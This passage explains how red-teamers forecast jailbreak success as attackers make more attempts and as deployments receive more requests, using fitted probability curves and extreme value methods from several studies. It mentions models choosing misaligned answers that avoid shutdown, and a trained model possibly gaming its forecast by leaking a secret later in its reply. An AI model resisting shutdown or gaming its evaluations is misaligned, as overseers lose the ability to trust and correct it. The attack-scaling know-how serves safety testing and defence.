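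Larsen also looked at the 454 pairs of prompt and model in which at least one of the 20 responses fully complied. The median number of attempts an attacker would expect to need was two, and for 69% of the pairs it was no more than five. These figures don't show how many attempts the harder requests would take, because they exclude pairs with no compliant response, and a sample of 20 responses would usually miss a failure probability of 1%.

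### Forecasting the effect of more attempts

A tester may have 100 attempts per request and want to know what an attacker could do with 1,000. Estimating each request's p from its share of successes and putting it into the formula for repeated attempts gives too low an answer. A request with no successes in 100 attempts gets an estimated p of zero, so its predicted chance of success is zero for any number of attempts.

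Feng and colleagues avoid this by estimating how p varies across the whole set of requests. They assume that it follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, a and b. The height of the curve at p is proportional to

p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b − 1)

When a is below 1, as it often is for jailbreaks, many requests have a p close to zero. The method fits a and b to the number of successes on each request, including requests with none.

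The share of requests still unbroken after N attempts is the average of (1 − p)^N over this distribution. Multiplying the curve by (1 − p)^N only changes its second exponent, so the average has an exact formula, and for large N it is close to

1 − ASR@N ≈ C × N^(−a)

where C doesn't depend on N. The reason is that the requests still unbroken after N attempts are mostly those with p below about 1/N, and the share of requests below a small value x is proportional to x^a. The same relation holds for the n attempts already made. Dividing one by the other removes C:

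(1 − ASR@N) / (1 − ASR@n) = (n / N)^a

This rearranges to

ASR@N = 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n / N)^a

Suppose an attack has broken 60% of requests after 100 attempts and a is 0.4. For 1,000 attempts, (100/1,000)^0.4 is about 0.40, so the unbroken share falls from 40% to about 16% and the ASR rises to about 84%. Each further tenfold increase in attempts leaves about 40% of the remaining requests unbroken, so the ASR reaches about 94% after 10,000 attempts.

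Feng and colleagues tested the method on 159 requests, using three attacks, two target models and two judges. From 100 attempts per request, they forecast the ASR after 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the obvious method. Both figures appear in the abstract and the main results, but the introduction gives the first as 1.25. The largest error was about 6 points, when the method predicted 82.5% and the true value was 88.6%.

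The forecast also needs a margin of error. If the standard error of a is 0.05 in the example, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3 to 0.5, which puts the forecast ASR after 1,000 attempts between 80% and 87%. This ASR range leaves out error in the starting 60% and assumes the Beta distribution is the right shape.

Small errors in a have a much larger effect on estimates of how many attempts an attacker needs. In the same example, breaking 95% of requests would take about 18,000 attempts if a is 0.4, but 6,400 if a is 0.5 and about 100,000 if a is 0.3. Feng and colleagues forecast this number to within about 20% in three cases, but all three true values were below 500 and the test had already used 200 attempts per request.

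Repeated attempts at each request matter more for these forecasts than for estimating an average. Increasing the attempts per request from 50 to 200 cut the average error from 2.3 to 1.3 points, while reducing the number of requests from 159 to 80 raised it only from 1.7 to 2.1 points. The fitted a and b describe one combination of requests, attack, model and judge, so a team can't reuse the values from someone else's test.

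### Whether the growth follows a fixed law

The formula assumes a power law, in which the same proportional increase in attempts always leaves the same fraction of the remaining requests unbroken. Biroli (2026) disputes this in *Escaping Alignment*. In tests on small open models, the exponent corresponding to *a* rose from about 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 at several hundred, with no sign of levelling off.

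Biroli borrows a model from physics and gives each prompt a barrier that an attempt must get over. A prompt with barrier E has a failure probability of e^(−E), so a barrier of 4.6 corresponds to 1% and a barrier of 9.2 to 0.01%. The barriers follow a bell curve across prompts, so the logarithms of the failure probabilities do too, which makes the probabilities log-normal. A log-normal distribution has fewer prompts with an extremely small failure probability than a Beta distribution does, so the attacker runs out of very hard prompts sooner and the unbroken share falls faster and faster.

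The table continues the example of an attack that has broken 60% of requests after 100 attempts. The log-normal curve, calculated from Biroli's formula, has the same value and slope as the power law at 100 attempts.

| Attempts | Power law (a = 0.4) | Log-normal | Every request equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 84% | 88% | almost 100% |
| 10,000 | 94% | 98% | almost 100% |

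At 10,000 attempts, the power law predicts that nearly four times as many requests are still unbroken as the log-normal does.

Biroli fitted the log-normal and Beta methods to results from up to 100 altered versions of each of 400 harmful requests, then checked their forecasts against 10,000 altered versions. On a 3B and a 7B Qwen 2.5 model, the log-normal forecast of the share of requests left unbroken was typically off by a factor of about 1.2. The Beta forecast was off by a factor of about 1.7 on the smaller model and 1.9 on the larger one. On the smaller model, the two forecasts were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts.

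When people checked a sample of the responses that this experiment's main judge had flagged as harmful on the 3B model, only 14% were. The measured success rates are therefore far too high, but the comparison between the methods is probably sounder. Biroli repeated the comparison with a stricter judge, whose flags people confirmed 79% of the time, and the log-normal forecasts were again more accurate. The experiment is also limited because most of its tests altered prompts by adding random noise to the numbers that represent them inside the model, which an outside attacker can't do.

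The results of Feng and colleagues also suggest that the exponent grows with the number of attempts. Their method's forecast for 1,000 attempts was too low in nine of twelve cases and too high in only two. Most of the errors were small, so the power law may still be good enough for a tenfold extrapolation.

Other researchers have reported even faster growth. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, found a power law when there was no jailbreak or only a weak one. With a jailbreak that is strong relative to the model's safety training, they found an additional exponential term:

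1 − ASR@N ≈ C × N^(−ν) × e^(−μN)

Whether the power law continues depends on the safest requests. If some have a failure probability arbitrarily close to zero, μ is zero and the power law continues. If the attack raises every request's failure probability to at least some minimum, that minimum determines μ, and the unbroken share eventually falls exponentially. With a minimum of 1%, fewer than 1 in 20,000 requests would remain unbroken after 1,000 attempts. Under attack, Llama 3.2 3B showed the exponential pattern, while a stronger OpenAI model continued to follow the power law.

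Biroli argues that an exponential pattern can come from using too few requests. Any finite list has a hardest request, and once the attacker has probably broken all the others, the curve depends only on that one. The chance that a single request remains unbroken always falls exponentially with the number of attempts. Biroli drew random subsets of the 400 requests and found that the exponential phase began later in larger subsets. This is good evidence that the size of the list caused the pattern in Biroli's data, but it doesn't show that list size also explains Halder and colleagues' results. A judge with a constant false-positive rate would also create an exponential phase, because every request would have at least a minimum chance of appearing to succeed.

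A tester can check whether the list of requests was too short by adding more. If the exponential phase moves to a higher number of attempts, the list probably was too short. If the phase does not move, the attack may have given every request a minimum failure probability. In that case, the tester should read a sample of the successes to rule out judge errors.

### What the curves mean for a defender

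How much a limit on attempts helps depends on the curve. Under the power law in the example, lowering the limit from 10,000 attempts to 1,000 increases the share of requests that stay safe from 6% to 16%. Under the log-normal, the same change increases it from 2% to 12%, so the limit does more to protect the hardest requests. Under exponential growth, almost every request breaks after several times 1/μ attempts, so a limit above that number has little effect.

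The curves also affect which requests a developer should protect first. Biroli points out that a wider spread of barriers around the same average makes a model weaker against a few attempts and stronger against very many, because the easiest requests break almost at once and the hardest take much longer. A provider that can limit attackers to a few dozen attempts should focus on the requests with the lowest barriers. For an open model that an attacker can query without limit, what stays safe depends on the requests with the highest barriers.

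When the curves disagree, a defender should use the one that predicts more failures and extrapolate no further than necessary. Direct measurement may be affordable for short chatbot prompts. At the price Hughes and colleagues paid for their attempts against GPT-4o, 1,000 attempts at each of 159 requests would cost about $90. Extrapolation is more useful for testing agents, whose runs are expensive, and for estimating the risk from attackers who could make hundreds of thousands of attempts.

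### Forecasting the worst of many requests

A deployed system's risk also grows with the number of different requests it receives. A test of 1,000 requests may contain none that is likely to cause a failure, while a million users' requests contain several. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict from a much smaller test how likely the worst request in a large deployment is to cause a failure.

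Their method comes from extreme value theory, which engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. It converts each request's failure probability into a score:

score = −log(−log p)

where log is the natural logarithm. The score rises with p and spreads out the very small probabilities. The method then takes the ten highest scores in the test and plots each one against the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high. For many distributions, the points at the extreme end lie close to a straight line. Extending the line gives the score that one request in 100,000 or one in a million should exceed.

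Suppose that in a test of 1,000 requests, one in 100 scores at least −2.5 and one in 1,000 scores at least −2.0. Each tenfold increase in rarity adds 0.5 to the score.

| Rarity of the request | Score | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (tested) | −2.5 | 0.0005% |
| 1 in 1,000 (tested) | −2.0 | 0.06% |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | −1.5 | 1.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | −1.0 | 6.6% |
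| 1 in 1,000,000 (forecast) | −0.5 | 19% |

With one response to each of the 1,000 requests, the tester would probably have seen no failures. The method can make the forecast only because it uses failure probabilities, which the tester has to calculate from token probabilities or estimate from many samples.

Jones and colleagues use the line to forecast the failure probability of the worst request, the share of requests whose failure probability exceeds a threshold such as 50%, and the chance of at least one failure when the system answers every request once. That chance can be high even if no single request is likely to fail.

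The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using two Claude models from 2024 and versions of both without safety training. The tests contained 100 to 1,000 requests. The simulated deployments contained 10,000 to 90,000 requests when forecasting the worst request, and 10,000 to 500,000 when forecasting the chance of at least one failure. To save computing, both kinds of forecast used the probability of one particular harmful sentence. Forecasts of the share of requests above a threshold used the probability of a key word in that sentence, because the probability of the whole sentence was usually very small. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast was off by a factor of 10. The comparison method fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones.

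| Quantity | Line through the ten highest scores | Bell curve fitted to all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Failure probability of the worst request | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of requests above a threshold | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 1.3 (from 1,000 requests) | 2.5 (from 1,000 requests) |

An average error of 1.7 is a factor of about 50, though a minority of very bad forecasts raises the average. For the worst request, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of 10. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake because they make a system look safer than it is.

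The bell curve's poor results here are compatible with Biroli's success with a log-normal. Forecasts over more attempts depend on the requests that are hardest to break, while forecasts over more requests depend on the easiest, and a curve can fit one end of the distribution well and the other badly. Biroli also applies the bell curve to log p, while Jones and colleagues apply it to the score.

In a more realistic test, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 responses to each request from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those containing a key piece of information. The forecasts of the worst request's failure probability were off by 17 percentage points on average. In 75% of cases, they were right about whether that probability would exceed 50%.

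The method can also be applied to context states. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, and measured how likely each one made Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose a misaligned answer, such as one that avoided a shutdown, to multiple-choice questions. The average error for the worst system prompt was 5 points, but it rose to 14 points in the cases that matter most, where no system prompt in the test had made the misaligned answer more likely than not.

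Angell and colleagues use their importance-sampling estimates to make a related forecast. If a share F of tested requests has a failure probability below some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new requests exceeds it is 1 − F^n. With F = 99.9% and 1,000 new requests, that chance is 63%. The forecasts were accurate when the researchers used 30% of 7,725 reworded requests to predict the other 70%. But the rewordings came from only 309 original requests, and versions of the same request appear to have been on both sides of the split, so this was an easier test than predicting the response to a new kind of request.

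### Rare kinds of request

The line forecasts poorly if the highest scores in the test don't represent the highest scores in use. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) tested such forecasts on real user prompts marked as toxic, measuring the chance that a response began with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven open models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

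The forecast error can be divided into three parts with different causes. The first is noise from fitting a line to a few points, which tends to make the forecast slightly too high when there are ten points. The second is curvature, since the scores may not follow a straight line beyond the test. The third arises when a rare kind of request is missing from the test. If one prompt in 100 million makes a model likely to comply with a harmful request, a test of a million prompts will probably contain none, while a deployment of ten billion will contain about 100. The line then describes only the ordinary prompts, and no forecasting method that uses only those prompts can correct the error unless the model's behaviour on them gives information about the rare ones.

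Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose training the model to make such forecasts more accurate. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test and a simulated deployment, then trained the model to reduce the error in predicting the deployment's results from the test's. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared error on new passwords by a factor of about 60 and also made the worst leaks much less likely. The training needs examples of rare attacks, so it can't improve forecasts for kinds of attack that nobody has collected. The model may also learn to score better without becoming safer, for instance by leaking the password later in its reply, although a check of longer replies found no leaks.

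### When the forecasts stop applying

All these methods assume that future attempts will resemble the tested ones. An attacker who learns from each failure breaks this assumption because p rises during the attack, as it did against GPT-5.5 in the browsing-agent test described earlier. Biroli excludes attacks such as GCG and PAIR, which build each prompt on the results of earlier ones. To forecast the risk from such an attacker, a tester can treat the whole adaptive attack as one attempt, run it from scratch many times, and apply the rule of three or the design effect to the results.

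A new context state can change every failure probability. For example, repeated attempts in Llama 2 7B's default state, however many, would not have revealed how vulnerable the conscientiousness prompt made it to the LAA jailbreak. Jones and colleagues could forecast the effect of new system prompts only because they drew the tested and untested prompts from the same source. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that, in a large enough deployment, a small difference between the tested and actual mix of requests can make the forecast for the worst request arbitrarily wrong.

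A model update has the same effect, because the old results describe a different set of failure probabilities. Testers shouldn't combine clean trials from before and after an update when they apply the rule of three. If a team ran 1,000 clean attempts on the old version and 100 on the new one, the upper limit on the new version's failure rate is 3%, not 0.27%.

Before relying on a forecast, a team can test it on existing data, for example by using the first 100 attempts to predict the next 900. To test how well the forecast handles kinds of request missing from the data, it can leave out all the prompts from one template or attack technique and see whether the rest predict the failure rate of the omitted prompts. Jones and colleagues also suggest updating the forecast during deployment, using the highest failure probability seen so far as a warning of how close the system is to a serious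 failure. This would detect a gradual change in what users ask, but a new attack technique could still succeed before it appeared in the data.
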